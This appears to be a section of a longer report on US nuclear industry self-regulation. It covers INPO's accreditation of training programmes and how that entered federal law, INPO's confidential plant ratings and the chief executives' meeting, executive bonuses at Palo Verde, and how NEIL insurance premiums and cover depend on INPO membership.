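INPO lists twelve training programmes that need accreditation. They cover shift managers, operators inside and outside the control room, shift technical advisers, engineers, maintenance staff, and instrument, chemistry and radiation technicians. Each programme's accreditation comes up for renewal every four years.

The programmes follow a method called the systems approach to training. The plant analyses what a job involves, works out what a trainee must learn, designs and runs the course, tests the trainees, and revises the course based on how they perform at work. For example, if mechanics keep reassembling a valve wrongly, the plant should check whether the course is at fault before having them all repeat it.

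To renew its accreditation, a plant first evaluates its own training programmes. A team from INPO and other utilities then visits and judges the programmes against written objectives, which INPO develops with the industry. There have been six objectives since 2002, and the first requires a plant to examine whether training has helped or harmed its performance, according to NRC's *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry* (2003).

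Managers from the plant then go before the National Nuclear Accrediting Board. The South Texas Project sent eight people to its hearing in Atlanta, according to USA Communications' *STP's Maintenance & Technical Training Programs Accreditation Renewed* (2019). Five members sit at a time, drawn from a pool of NRC nominees and people from utilities, colleges and universities, and industrial training outside the nuclear field. At most two of the five may represent utilities, so they can't outvote the rest. When sending out the final training rule, Bahadur explained in *Implementation of Commission Action* (1993) that the NRC's nominees have a full vote but can't be on its staff. INPO supports the Board but leaves the decision to it.

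The Board can renew accreditation, put a programme on probation for a set period, or withdraw accreditation. It can also defer a first accreditation. Probation or withdrawal triggers INPO's procedure for escalating concerns to the utility's board.

According to NRC notes from the early years, INPO sent a programme to the Board only when it felt confident that the programme would pass, so few were likely to fail. Later hearings seem to have been tougher. NRC staff who watched hearings in 2003 noted that Board members were sceptical of glowing reports from the visiting teams.

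### How accreditation entered the law

Section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 directed the NRC to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" establishing "instructional requirements" for training at nuclear plants. The wording caused years of argument, because companies may ignore guidance but must obey requirements.

In February 1984 the NRC's staff proposed a binding rule on training. The Board had accredited its first five programmes, at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, only the previous August. INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, warned the commissioners that a rule would "end the march to excellence", according to the NRC staff history *Training and Qualification*. The industry argued that utilities would settle for the legal minimum if there was one. This argument was plainly self-interested, but the NRC could test it by giving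 the industry some time without a rule.

In a policy statement of March 1985, the NRC endorsed INPO's accreditation programme and put off new training rules for two years, provided that the industry kept its promises. INPO set up a national training academy that September, and within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. Its president, Zack Pate, promised to publicly identify any utility that missed its deadlines, which would then "suffer considerable public embarrassment". In 1988 the NRC judged the programme effective and kept the policy. The threat of a rule probably made the industry act faster, although INPO had begun accrediting programmes before the NRC's staff proposed a rule.

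The campaign group Public Citizen sued to get the rule anyway. Its first case failed on timing, but it won the second in April 1990. Chief Judge Wald (1990) described the choice as between mandatory requirements and a statement that "encourages, but does not compel". According to *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990), ELR's summary of the ruling, the court found "guidance" ambiguous but held that "requirements" clearly meant binding rules.

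In *Nuclear Management and Resources Council, Inc., Petitioner v. Public Citizen, et al*, the Department of Justice (1990) told the Supreme Court that the appeals court's ruling made the words about guidance meaningless, but it filed no appeal of its own. One appeals judge who disagreed with the ruling had suggested that the NRC could write regulations keeping most of the flexibility it wanted, and the NRC expected to do that. The Supreme Court turned down the industry's appeal in November.

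In 1991 the NRC's commissioners rejected their staff's first draft of a training rule as too prescriptive and told the staff to cover the same jobs as the industry's programme. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.120, followed in April 1993. It requires every plant to use the systems approach to training for nine categories of staff. These match the industry's list, except that they leave out licensed control-room operators, whom another rule covers. The NRC expected the rule to change nothing at plants with accredited programmes.

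Public Citizen had therefore won a binding rule whose content came largely from the industry, but the NRC could still enforce it. In June 2000, NRC inspectors found that the Nine Mile Point plant in New York had failed to revise several training courses when staff performed badly at work, and they could treat this as a breach of the 1993 rule.

### How the NRC treats an accredited programme

A plant can meet the rule without accreditation, but the NRC then inspects its programmes for compliance. For accredited programmes, the NRC mostly watches the accreditation process instead. Its staff observe some team visits and hearings, and its resident inspectors read the accreditation reports.

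The NRC inspects an accredited programme when it sees signs of trouble. The NRC's annual training reports for 1999 to 2004 record dedicated training inspections at only four sites. Control-room operators get much closer attention, because the NRC examines and licenses them itself. In 2004 alone, inspectors evaluated the continuing training of licensed operators more than 30 times. The NRC therefore relies on accreditation most for workers such as mechanics, chemistry technicians and engineers, who need no federal licence.

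Under NRC's *Training and Qualification Effectiveness* (2026), in effect since January 2026, probation alone should not lead to a full training inspection. NRC staff read the accreditation report, discuss it with the plant, and take further action only if the weaknesses matter for safety. The Board judges programmes against a "standard of excellence", so a programme can fall short of it and still meet the legal requirements.

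Withdrawal would be more serious, because the NRC could no longer assume that the plant was obeying the rule. The plant would have to explain how it was complying, or how it would start to. The NRC would normally inspect the plant, then reconsider the scope and frequency of its inspections at least once a year until the plant regained accreditation. The older policy was stricter, requiring an immediate inspection if the withdrawal involved a safety-significant problem or a breakdown in the training process. The Board has never withdrawn accreditation, so neither version has been tested in practice.

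### Probation at Three Mile Island and six other plants

In December 2004 the Board put training at Three Mile Island on probation. AmerGen was still running the plant's undamaged Unit 1, and a quarter of its control-room crews had failed a test of shutting the reactor down safely in adverse conditions. AmerGen made 450 changes to its training and its system for correcting problems, and every crew passed in 2005, according to AP's *Three Mile Island plant reaccredited*. The Board then ended the probation, which had lasted less than a year, and renewed accreditation for a full four years.

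Union officials blamed job cuts, which had reduced the workforce by more than 30 per cent since 1999. The company denied this but admitted that it had not lined up replacements for instructors who took early retirement, and its spokesman acknowledged that it had "kind of lost focus".

The NRC did little in public. The 2005 edition of its *Annual Report* shows that it had already recorded several training faults at the plant in 2004, including the crews' poor test performance, and graded them at its lowest level of significance. The summary of findings in *Three Mile Island Station, Unit 1* (2005), the NRC's inspection report for the quarter when probation began, does not mention accreditation. The reactor ran at or near full power that quarter except for three short reductions to repair steam leaks.

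Probation therefore didn't shut the plant. At the ordinary prices used earlier, a shutdown costs a 1,000-megawatt reactor nearly $1 million a day. AP gave no figure for what the 450 changes cost, but they would have had to be very expensive to match even a few weeks of closure. AmerGen would have had to retrain the failed crews anyway, so the wider changes are better evidence that probation itself had an effect. The NRC had made no threat that would explain them.

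The Board had used probation more widely in 2000, applying it to technical programmes at six plants. That was a lot for one year, given that the eight Board meetings NRC staff attended in 2000 covered technical programmes from only 15 sites. INPO set up a task force to find out what had gone wrong. It found that senior managers had not been involved, that plants ran courses for their own sake rather than to improve performance, and that they treated preparing for accreditation as a once-per-cycle task.

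In its 2001 *Annual Report*, the NRC praised the Board for imposing these probations. The NRC's resident inspectors found no safety-significant training problems when they read INPO's reports that year. The NRC did not name the six plants, so outsiders can't trace how long each took to recover or how much it spent.

The share of human-performance problems that the NRC attributed to training fell from 7.2 per cent in 2000 to 3.5 per cent in 2004. The probations may have helped, but some of the decline may just reflect how NRC staff classified the problems. The NRC said it could not tell how much of another category, poor work practices and skills, was due to training.

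Accreditation did not prevent a long decline at Indian Point 2 in New York. A high proportion of its crews failed their annual test, and the NRC provisionally graded the failures at its second most serious level. In 2002 inspectors concluded that the underlying problems had affected other parts of operator training for at least three years, even though audits had criticised the training at least once a year since 1998. The plant was presumably accredited throughout, since the Board has never withdrawn accreditation.

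### Why failing accreditation differs from a poor rating

Accreditation has a pass mark, which makes a bad result harder to explain away than a poor INPO rating, because a plant rated 3 instead of 2 has done worse but has not failed. But a plant confident of passing accreditation has little reason to improve further, whereas a rating can reward improvement at most levels.

Accreditation is also more public than a rating, though less than Pate's promise suggests. Plants announce their renewals, as in USA Communications' *Hope Creek Operations Training Programs Accreditation Renewed* (2019), so a missing announcement may raise questions. The press learned of the probation at Three Mile Island. But INPO treats the details of accreditation results as private, and the NRC's older policy was to leave a programme's accreditation status out of its inspection reports. In 1999 plants usually told the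 resident inspector what the Board had decided, but they didn't have to.

Failure also gets the regulator's attention, although probation leads to a review and not necessarily a penalty. The Board's standard is higher than the legal one, so the Board can act while a plant is still obeying the law and has time to recover. This probably makes probation easier for members to impose, since they needn't fear that it will close the plant.

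Board members seem to think about the consequences of their decisions. Before a hearing in 2002, and again in 2003, NRC observers heard members ask INPO's staff what harm probation would do to the plant. The NRC raised this with INPO so that such worries would not influence decisions, according to the 2004 edition of its *Annual Report*. The question may have been innocent, but concern about harming a plant might make the Board hesitate to withdraw accreditation even when the plant deserved to lose it.

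### The objection to delegated power

Critics can object that a private body is exercising public power. Congress told the NRC to set training requirements, but in practice a board outside the government largely decides which plants can avoid closer federal inspection of their training. The industry helps write the standards, and the public can't see the full reasons for the board's decisions.

The NRC keeps the legal power. Accreditation is optional, and losing it does not in itself break the law. The NRC can inspect any programme at any time, and it reviews changes to the accreditation objectives. The NRC's agreement with INPO also keeps it from copying INPO's training documents into its own, so that those documents do not accidentally become federal requirements.

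This is convincing as a point of law but less so as a description of practice. By 2007 every American plant had accredited programmes. The closed Palisades plant in Michigan also won accreditation in five disciplines as it prepared to restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation*. The NRC could probably detect a lenient Board through its own operator exams, but for other staff it would have to notice their mistakes at work, which the inspection cuts of 2026 make harder.

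The results so far are fairly good. In *Nuclear Worker Training*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, even Lochbaum (2016), a critic of the industry, judged training "considerably broader and better" than before the 1979 accident. Control-room operators now routinely spend every sixth week in retraining, and every plant has ready access to a simulator. But Lochbaum also pointed to six recent events that poor training had made worse. At one plant, the owner had dropped training for certain refuelling tasks, and years later untrained workers failed to put the reactor vessel's head back on properly. Lochbaum credited the improvement to the federal rule and the lawsuit that forced it. The industry would credit accreditation, which came first. The effects of the two are hard to separate because the NRC wrote its rule to fit accreditation.

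## Confidential ratings, the chief executives' meeting and pay

The INPO rating covers the whole plant, while accreditation covers only its training. INPO doesn't publish the rating, and no federal rule attaches a consequence to it. Operators still want a good one because NEIL charges highly rated plants lower premiums and the heads of all the other utilities hear the result.

### From findings to a grade

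INPO looks at figures such as how consistently a plant runs, how well its safety systems perform and the total radiation its workers receive. But *Changing Business as Usual*, the Deepwater Horizon commission's 2011 account, calls the on-site assessment the "real backbone" of the work. There is no checklist to add up, so the grade seems to be experienced people's judgement of the whole plant. Each team reviews its conclusions with INPO's president, which probably helps keep grades consistent between teams.

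INPO was using the scale by the late 1980s, when it last gave a plant a 5. A 5 means significant operational problems and triggers a shutdown, which has to come from the owner or the NRC because INPO can't order one. After a 4, the utility's chief executive has to explain the plant's problems to the other chief executives. The commission doesn't define 2 and 3, but its figures for the distribution of grades give some idea of what they meant in practice. The site numbers below are its percentages applied to the 66 sites of the time.

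| Grade | Share of grades | Approximate number of sites | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | 26 | Praise in front of the whole conference |
| 2 | 40 to 50% | 26 to 33 | No special treatment |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15% | 7 to 10 | Questions from other chief executives; for a 4, a compulsory explanation |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | 0 | Shutdown |

A 3 put a plant in roughly the bottom seventh of the industry, even though it is the middle of the scale. A 2 was an ordinary result. This may have been different in the 1980s, when INPO was still giving 5s. If INPO has raised its standards as plants improved, a plant that earned a 2 in 1988 might get a 3 today.

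### The meeting in November

INPO holds a conference for chief executives each year, usually in November, with speakers from nuclear companies and other industries. During the conference, INPO's president meets privately with only the utility heads (26 in 2011) and reveals the rating of every site. Any chief executive with a plant rated 4 has to explain the rating in that meeting. Those with other low-rated plants typically describe what they are doing about the causes.

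The chief executives already know their own grades from the exit meetings, so they can rehearse their explanations well. In November they face a new audience and cannot send a deputy instead, since attendance was mandatory, according to Claims Journal.

The Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that the meeting is meant to lay out the facts and not to shame anyone, but people in the industry make it sound less gentle. Jim von Suskil, who oversaw nuclear matters at NRG Energy, told Claims Journal that the chief executives "are really challenged by their peers" about what they have done and how they will improve. Michael Morris of American Electric Power rated INPO "80 percent more serious" than any other organisation Morris dealt with, and said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." Both were speaking in 2010, when a presidential commission was considering INPO as a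 model for the oil industry, so they had some reason to make INPO sound formidable. Their accounts are still compatible with the commission's, because a meeting intended to help can be very uncomfortable for the person whose plant is under discussion.

Other chief executives may offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. They may also press for a change of management, and the commission credits the meeting with enabling the industry to "clean out" poor managers.

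At the larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants rated 1. A former chief nuclear officer (the executive in charge of a utility's reactors) compared this to winning an Academy Award. About 40 per cent of sites are on the list. The other guests can work out which plants missed the top grade, but they can't tell a 2 from a 4. Almost no one besides the chief executives learns which plants were rated worst.

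### Why chief executives care

The chief executive who decides whether to buy the $10 million safety measure in the earlier example doesn't pay for it personally, but has to stand up in front of the other chief executives. Fairly mild embarrassment can therefore change how a company spends a large sum. A fine affects the chief executive less directly, because shareholders pay it.

With only 26 people and seven to ten low-rated sites, the group can discuss each site individually, and each chief executive can remember what the others promised. They meet several times a year and hear new grades the following November, so a promise made just to get through an awkward meeting is likely to come up again. The commission quotes one chief executive as saying that the process gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

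It also matters that everyone in the room is a chief executive. A site manager who dislikes INPO's findings can complain to the chief executive, who has nobody more senior at the meeting to complain to. Excuses about cost are also less convincing to someone who has paid for the same repair. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) describes INPO's board members as "critical of their peers" and willing to help deliver INPO's message, even to their own teams.

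The system would not work if the chief executives thought the grades were wrong. INPO matches industry salaries to hire people who know the work, and in 2011 about 250 of its roughly 400 staff were nuclear technical personnel. Ellis called the evaluation standards an "open book quiz". Members help write the standards and know them in advance, so a chief executive can't easily object that the evaluation was unfair.

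Privacy makes it easier to admit a problem. A chief executive who says in the private meeting that a reactor is badly run may be offered engineers to help, whereas saying so in public would bring pressure from shareholders, lawyers and politicians. The confidentiality has not been perfect. The public library of the NRC (2020) holds INPO's evaluations of the Hatch and Browns Ferry plants from 1982 and 1983, among others, released after a freedom-of-information request, and Public Citizen later obtained 56 more recent reports. INPO carried on after both, so the arrangement can evidently survive occasional disclosure, but that doesn't mean it could survive regular publication.

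Finally, the utilities have had relatively little to hide from each other. Ellis noted that they are mostly regional companies with limited competition, nearly identical technology and no intellectual property concerns, but added on the same slide that the regional pattern was changing. Where owners sell power into the same market, one company's long shutdown can raise the price its neighbours receive, which makes frank discussion of plant problems a little more delicate.

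### What has changed since 2011

The conference still takes place, and its November 2025 programme included a conversation between INPO's Jeff Place and David Wright, who then chaired the NRC. Ellis still listed numerical grades among INPO's tools in 2015, but it is less clear whether INPO's president still reads them out. In the January 2026 interview with Gallier, Place sorted stations into four categories of monitoring and did not mention the 1-to-5 scale. That is weak evidence of a change, since the interview was about strategy and the grades are confidential. But the monitoring categories are also a ranking, and INPO updates its view of a station far more often than it carries out a full review.

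Chief executives also no longer have to wait until the annual meeting in November to see where they stand. Since about 2023, all the stations that INPO and WANO's Atlanta centre cover have reported the same data, and a utility can compare its own reactors with the rest of the industry on INPO's digital platform. This probably makes the meeting less surprising and keeps some pressure on executives during the rest of the year, although a chart is easier to ignore than a room full of colleagues.

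### Where the pressure weakens

In 2011 at least 80 per cent of grades were a 1 or a 2. Plants may have become much better, or INPO may have become reluctant to give bad grades. Outsiders can't tell which without a public series of grades over the years. The commission noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists had at times criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and had asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

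The question is more pressing because INPO wants 90 per cent of stations in the category that needs least attention by 2030, up from just under 70 per cent. INPO itself decides which category a station belongs in, so it could meet the target by improving the plants or by relaxing the standard. Its second target for the decade helps to show which is happening. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", meaning those it regards as precursors to more significant ones. Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten the annual targets for these events every year. If the share of stations in the best category kept rising after such events had stopped falling, leniency would be the most obvious explanation.

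A top grade is less flattering when 60 plants have one than when 10 do, even if the plants have really improved. The few plants with low grades would stand out more, however, so the meeting might stop motivating average operators but continue to motivate the worst.

Mergers cause a different problem, because a chief executive with many plants will often have a bad one somewhere and can point to the good ones. This is probably less embarrassing than running a single plant that everybody knows is in trouble. If one site in ten has a low grade and grades at different sites are independent, the head of a company with one site has a 10 per cent chance of having to explain a low grade in a given year, while the head of a company with ten sites has a 65 per cent chance of having to explain at least one. Sites in the same fleet share management, so their grades are not really independent, but the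 general point holds.

There are also fewer chief executives to embarrass a poorly rated peer. INPO had 26 members in 2011 and 22 at the start of 2025, and the largest owners pay the largest dues. The head of a one-plant company may hesitate to criticise someone who runs a dozen reactors and might one day buy their plant. This is an inference, not an observed effect. A large owner may also police its own plants better than several small owners did.

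Some executives don't respond to peer pressure, which depends on their caring what their peers think, or at least fearing what those peers might do next. INPO reported serious problems at Peach Bottom from December 1984, and the plant was still in bad enough shape in 1987 for the NRC to shut it down.

### One nuclear chief's bonus

The chief nuclear officer does not attend the chief executives' private meeting. Pay is one way to give that person a stake in outside evaluations. Before the annual meeting, listed companies have to send shareholders a proxy statement that describes how they pay their top executives.

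Pinnacle West's *2017 Proxy Statement* (2017) gives an unusually detailed example. Pinnacle West owns Arizona Public Service (APS), which operates the three-reactor Palo Verde plant. In 2016 Randall Edington, its nuclear chief, had a target bonus of $715,000. Half depended on APS's earnings and half on the plant's performance, and each measure could pay between nothing and twice its target amount. The table groups the plant's fifteen measures and converts their weights into dollars.

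| Measure | Weight | Amount at target | Amount earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS earnings | 50% | $357,500 | $396,825 |
| Share of maximum output that the plant produced | 10% | $71,500 | $143,000 |
| Operating and capital budgets | 10% | $71,500 | $143,000 |
| Length of two planned outages | 5% | $35,750 | $35,750 |
| Worker safety, radiation exposure and reactor control | 11.25% | $80,438 | $160,875 |
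| Equipment reliability, correction of faults and similar | 13.75% | $98,313 | $196,625 |
| Total | 100% | $715,000 | $1,076,075 |

The plant earned the maximum on every measure except the length of its spring outage. The outage took 36 days against a target of 31, so that measure paid nothing.

The only measure on the list with INPO in its name is the "INPO Recordable Rate", which has a weight of 2.5 per cent. Judging by its place among the employee measures and its target of 0.110 or less, it is a rate of injuries, not the plant's grade. Edington received $35,750 for it.

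A separate bonus of up to $125,000 came closer to rewarding a good INPO rating. It had four conditions: high output, no NRC findings above the lowest level of significance, no "substantive cross-cutting issues" (the NRC's term for a weakness across several areas of a plant's work), and "no decline in key regulatory and oversight evaluations and assessments". The last condition probably covered INPO's evaluation, although the company didn't name it. Edington received the full amount, about a tenth of that year's cash bonuses.

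Pinnacle West had been more explicit for 2012. One of the four conditions for that year's $125,000 was that INPO accredit all of Palo Verde's maintenance and technical training programmes, and the company also paid that sum in full. This tied an executive's pay directly to an INPO process, but that process was accreditation, which plants very rarely fail.

The link has since become harder to see. According to Pinnacle West's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the current nuclear chief, Adam Heflin, earned a bonus of $998,925 for 2025. The half tied to the plant's performance depended on injuries, a performance index, output, outages and budgets, and none of the measures mentions INPO. Neither the 2016 nor the 2025 bonus plan lists INPO's 1-to-5 grade, possibly because a company that offered a bonus for a 1 would have to tell shareholders whether it had paid, which would reveal the grade.

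Donald Brandt, Pinnacle West's chief executive in 2016, could earn a bonus of up to about $2.63 million, of which at most $197,000 depended on results at the Palo Verde nuclear plant. For a chief executive paid this way, the November meeting is probably a stronger motive than the bonus.

### The risk of gaming

A bonus can also discourage the spending that an INPO finding calls for. Suppose Palo Verde had spent an extra $10 million on operations late in 2016 to fix a problem. If the full amount had come off APS's earnings, Edington's bonus would have shrunk by $71,500. The plant was $8.7 million under its operating budget, so the repair would also have pushed it over, costing Edington up to another $107,250. He could have lost up to $178,750 in total, more than the entire $125,000 bonus for good evaluations and the other three conditions. The actual loss would have been smaller, since tax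 relief and the plant's other owners would have absorbed part of the cost, but Edington would have lost least by putting off the repair until the next year's budget. In 2025 Palo Verde did exceed its operating budget, and Heflin lost a payment worth up to $57,000.

Making the INPO grade a large part of the bonus would correct that balance but create new problems. INPO's teams rely on plant staff to speak frankly, and employees who know that a poor grade will cost their boss $100,000 may say less. The boss may also put more effort into preparing for the visit than into running the plant between visits. Reviewers borrowed from other utilities would be helping to set the pay of executives whose staff might later review the reviewers' own plants. Some of those executives also help to govern INPO; Heflin has served on its board.

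A bonus's effect also depends on its exact condition. A bonus for "no decline" rewards the head of a plant rated 4 for keeping it at 4. With full reviews only every four years, it could also pay out in most years without a thorough review of the plant. A bonus only for a 1 gives no incentive to the head of a plant that has no hope of reaching that rating soon, and it puts great pressure on reviewers when a plant is between a 1 and a 2.

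Palo Verde's bonus plan already has a cutoff like this. In both 2016 and 2025, the nuclear chief would have lost the entire earnings half of the bonus if the plant's overall score had fallen below its target. For Edington, that half was worth $396,825. The score was far above the target in both years, but in a worse year a single disputed measurement could have decided whether that half was paid.

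## Insurance: how a rating reaches the premium

Palo Verde's bonus plans do not mention the INPO grade, but the grade does affect what a company pays NEIL, the industry's mutual insurer. The saving from a good grade is probably small next to what a reactor earns in a few days. A company that left INPO could lose its NEIL cover, which would hurt it far more than a higher premium, but no operator has ever tested this.

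### Cover for the public and cover for the plant

Nuclear companies insure separately against harm to the public and damage to their own plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs claims by the public. Congress passed it to ensure that accident victims would be paid and to encourage private companies that feared enormous claims (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*). The act therefore limits the industry's liability.

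The plant's own liability policy pays first. In 2023 a plant normally needed $450 million of cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Indian Point Energy Center; Exemption* (2023), which let the owner of that closed plant reduce it to $100 million. If claims exceed the policy, every reactor operator has to contribute. Since 2023 the maximum contribution for one accident has been about $158 million per reactor. The scheme included 96 reactors in August 2022, according to the pool of insurers that runs it (American Nuclear Insurers' *Notification of Change in the Number of Power Reactors* (2022)), so the operators could together raise roughly $15 billion.

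The scheme gives every operator a legal stake in the others' safety, but it doesn't seem to reward a good INPO rating. In 1991 GAO reported that the liability insurers did not receive INPO's evaluation reports.

NEIL did receive them. It sells property insurance, which pays to repair and decontaminate a damaged plant, and replacement-power insurance, which pays part of the extra cost of producing or buying the electricity the plant can no longer supply. Its property policy covers sudden accidents and excludes corrosion, fatigue and other damage that builds up over time, so an owner that neglects a pipe for ten years has to pay for the new pipe.

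### How members pay for one another's accidents

Operators report their property insurance to the NRC every year, and some attach the whole policy. *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Wilson, 2002) includes the policy that began in October 2001 for the South Texas Project, a site with two reactors. *Errata* (Clark, 2015) includes the site's 2014 policy. The table compares the primary policies, which pay first after an accident. The site had further NEIL cover on top of them.

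| South Texas primary policy | From October 2001 | From April 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual premium | $1,323,600 | $4,785,000 |
| Largest extra payment, as a multiple of the premium | 5 | 10 |
| Largest extra payment | $6,618,000 | $47,850,000 |
| Most that NEIL pays for one accident | $500 million | $1.5 billion |

The extra payment makes the mutual's members responsible for one another's losses. If NEIL needs money for losses at any member's plant, its board can demand more from all members, up to the maximum in each policy. Members have 20 business days to pay. They remain liable for six years after the end of the policy year, even if they leave or NEIL cancels their insurance. If one member fails to pay, the board can ask the others for more, again up to their maximum.

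South Texas's possible bill rose sevenfold between the two policies, while the cover tripled. If 60 sites each owed as much as South Texas could have owed in 2014, a full call would raise about $2.9 billion, enough for almost two accidents at the policy limit. NEIL has never made such a call, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*. Before making one, it can stop the payments it makes to policyholders in good years. It also requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, so that they can pay if it does call.

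In the earlier formula, the call is part of S, the loss to a firm that did nothing wrong. It is smaller than the $200 million in the invented example, but much easier to estimate than damage to a firm's reputation, because the contract states the maximum in dollars. The risk of a call gives members a reason to want NEIL to be strict with badly run plants.

But insurance also reduces L, the loss to the operator that has the accident. In the example, an accident cost the operator $5 billion, and a $10 million safety measure saved it an expected $5 million a year. If NEIL paid $1.5 billion of the damage, the measure would save the operator only $3.5 million a year. The operator would then need an extra incentive of $6.5 million, instead of $5 million, to buy the measure.

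NEIL could cancel out this effect by charging safer plants less. The measure would save NEIL an expected $1.5 million a year (0.001 × $1.5 billion), so it could take that much off the premium without losing money. For South Texas in 2014, this would have been a discount of about 31 per cent. But NEIL has to know which plants are safer to offer the right discount.

### How NEIL learns the rating

NEIL has asked for INPO's findings since at least 1984. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a director of Philadelphia Electric that NEIL had required the company, as a condition of insurance, to direct INPO to send NEIL every evaluation report on the company's reactors. The company had done so on 13 November 1984. Its president later forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

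GAO's 1991 account fits this arrangement. It lists NEIL alongside the member utilities as a recipient of the reports, though it also names NEIL, apparently by mistake, among the insurers that did not receive them. Access seems to have been tighter by 2011. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, NEIL could visit INPO's office at least once a year to look at the ratings but did not get copies.

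The simplest explanation is that INPO stopped sending copies between 1991 and 2011. A plausible reason is that every extra copy increased the risk of a leak like the one to Public Citizen. But the accounts may also describe different documents, since the two older accounts concern the written reports and the 2011 account concerns the grades. NEIL may have received the reports throughout, but been able to view the grades only without receiving copies.

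In either case, NEIL could go months between annual visits without learning of a bad grade. If INPO gives a plant the worst grade, a 5, the 2014 policy requires the owner to tell NEIL within seven days and pay an additional premium. Telling NEIL is a condition of the insurance, so an owner that hid a 5 might not be covered if an accident happened.

INPO has also used NEIL to put pressure on a company. In the 1988 letter, Pate asked for NEIL to receive the letter and its attachments, which criticised Philadelphia Electric's head office as well as its Peach Bottom plant. An insurer learns much more from such a letter than from a rating between 1 and 5.

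### What a good rating saves

The size of the discount for a good rating does not appear to be public. The 2011 account gives no figure, and the South Texas policy refers to a separate manual for calculating premiums. The policy does give some idea of how much a discount could be worth.

A 10 per cent discount on South Texas's primary premium in 2014 would have saved $478,500 a year. At the ordinary prices used earlier, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns that much above its running costs in about 12 hours. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. The discount would take about 21 years to save that much.

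Place's figure may be too high, since it equals more than ten days of a reactor's ordinary earnings and Place was arguing for INPO's value at the time. But even if a simple shutdown cost only $2 million, avoiding one would save as much as four years of the discount. An owner who follows INPO's advice for financial reasons probably does so mainly because a well-run plant breaks down less.

In the invented example, even free primary insurance would not have changed the operator's mind. The whole premium was $4,785,000, and the operator already needed a little over $5 million a year before insurance widened the gap.

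The full saving is larger than these figures suggest, because owners also pay for excess and replacement-power cover. If a site's premiums totalled three times the primary one, a 10 per cent discount on all of them would be worth about $1.4 million. A lower premium also reduces what the owner might have to pay for other members' accidents. If the most it could owe were ten times its premium, the $478,500 discount would cut South Texas's maximum payment by $4,785,000.

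The surcharge for a 5 might be heavier, but its size isn't public either, and 5s are very rare.

NEIL relies on its own engineers and loss control standards as well as on INPO. The standards include minimum requirements for a plant to be insurable. When a plant fails one of these requirements, NEIL can raise its premium or its deductible (the part of a loss that the owner pays), normally from the 31st day after a written warning. It can also suspend cover for the property concerned. If NEIL finds a dangerous condition, it can ask the owner to shut down the equipment immediately and can suspend cover at once if the owner refuses.

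Suspension is probably a stronger incentive than the discount, because it could leave the owner to pay the full cost of an accident. But it applies to far fewer problems. NEIL's engineers can tie a suspension to a particular pump or fire door, but they would find it hard to tie one to an INPO finding that managers tolerate low standards. For such problems, NEIL has to rely on the premium or on the threat to withdraw cover from the whole plant.

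### From INPO membership to the operating licence

An NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.54(w), requires operators to take reasonable steps to obtain enough property insurance to stabilise and decontaminate a site after an accident. The minimum is $1.06 billion per site, or whatever amount private insurers generally offer if that is less. An operator can instead show the NRC that it has equivalent protection from another source.

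The rule protects the public more than the owner. Under the South Texas policy, once the estimated cost of making the site safe exceeds $100 million, NEIL normally has to pay that cost before it pays for repairs.

NEIL expects its members to belong to INPO. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a company that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight, but in practice NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending the company's cover.

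Under the 2014 policy, a company whose INPO membership was suspended would have five business days to tell NEIL. If neither the company nor anyone else told NEIL, the policy would end automatically. Even if the company reported the suspension, NEIL's board could cancel the policy on 60 days' notice.

The company would struggle to find another insurer. NEIL insures essentially all American nuclear utility property, according to Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019), and in June 2026 the rating agency AM Best still described NEIL's position in the industry as exclusive. A very large utility might persuade the NRC that it could pay for a billion-dollar clean-up itself, but a company with one plant probably couldn't, and the NRC could then take action against its licence.

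INPO can therefore threaten a company's right to run a reactor with no legal power of its own. But the threat only works if INPO's board, NEIL's board and the NRC each decide to act. The utilities govern INPO and own NEIL, so they would be acting against a fellow utility. They would also have a reason to hesitate, because an accident at an uninsured plant could leave a contaminated site that nobody could afford to clean up, which would damage the whole industry's reputation.

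No operator has left INPO, so nobody has ever had to make these decisions. The threat may be strong enough to deter companies from leaving, or they may find membership useful enough to stay without it.

The 2011 account concludes that utilities have a "tremendous financial incentive" to carry out INPO's recommendations. They do have that incentive to belong to INPO, but it is more doubtful that they have it for any single recommendation. A company can stay a member for years while fixing its maintenance backlog slowly, and as far as the policy shows, the most NEIL would do about a mediocre rating is charge the company a higher premium.

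NEIL may also suspend a plant's cover immediately if the NRC suspends the plant's licence or orders it to shut down. The owner would then lose both its income and its insurance, and would still owe its share of other members' losses.

Insurance may also matter for the new reactor companies that have not joined INPO. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. So even if a start-up sees INPO as red tape, its insurer may ask for much the same practices.

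### The claim for Crystal River 3

NEIL's largest known claim came from construction work at the Crystal River 3 plant in Florida. In autumn 2009, workers cut an opening in the containment wall to replace the steam generators and found that the concrete had split into layers. The owner, Progress Energy, repaired the wall, but another section split in March 2011. Duke Energy, which had since taken over Progress, announced in February 2013 that it would close the plant permanently. After mediation, NEIL paid a total of $835 million.

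That is about 175 times South Texas's primary premium for 2014. Spread evenly over the 66 sites of the time, it comes to nearly $13 million per site, or two to three years of that premium. NEIL has never called for extra payments, so it presumably paid from money it already held. Members would still have borne the cost indirectly, through smaller distributions or higher premiums.

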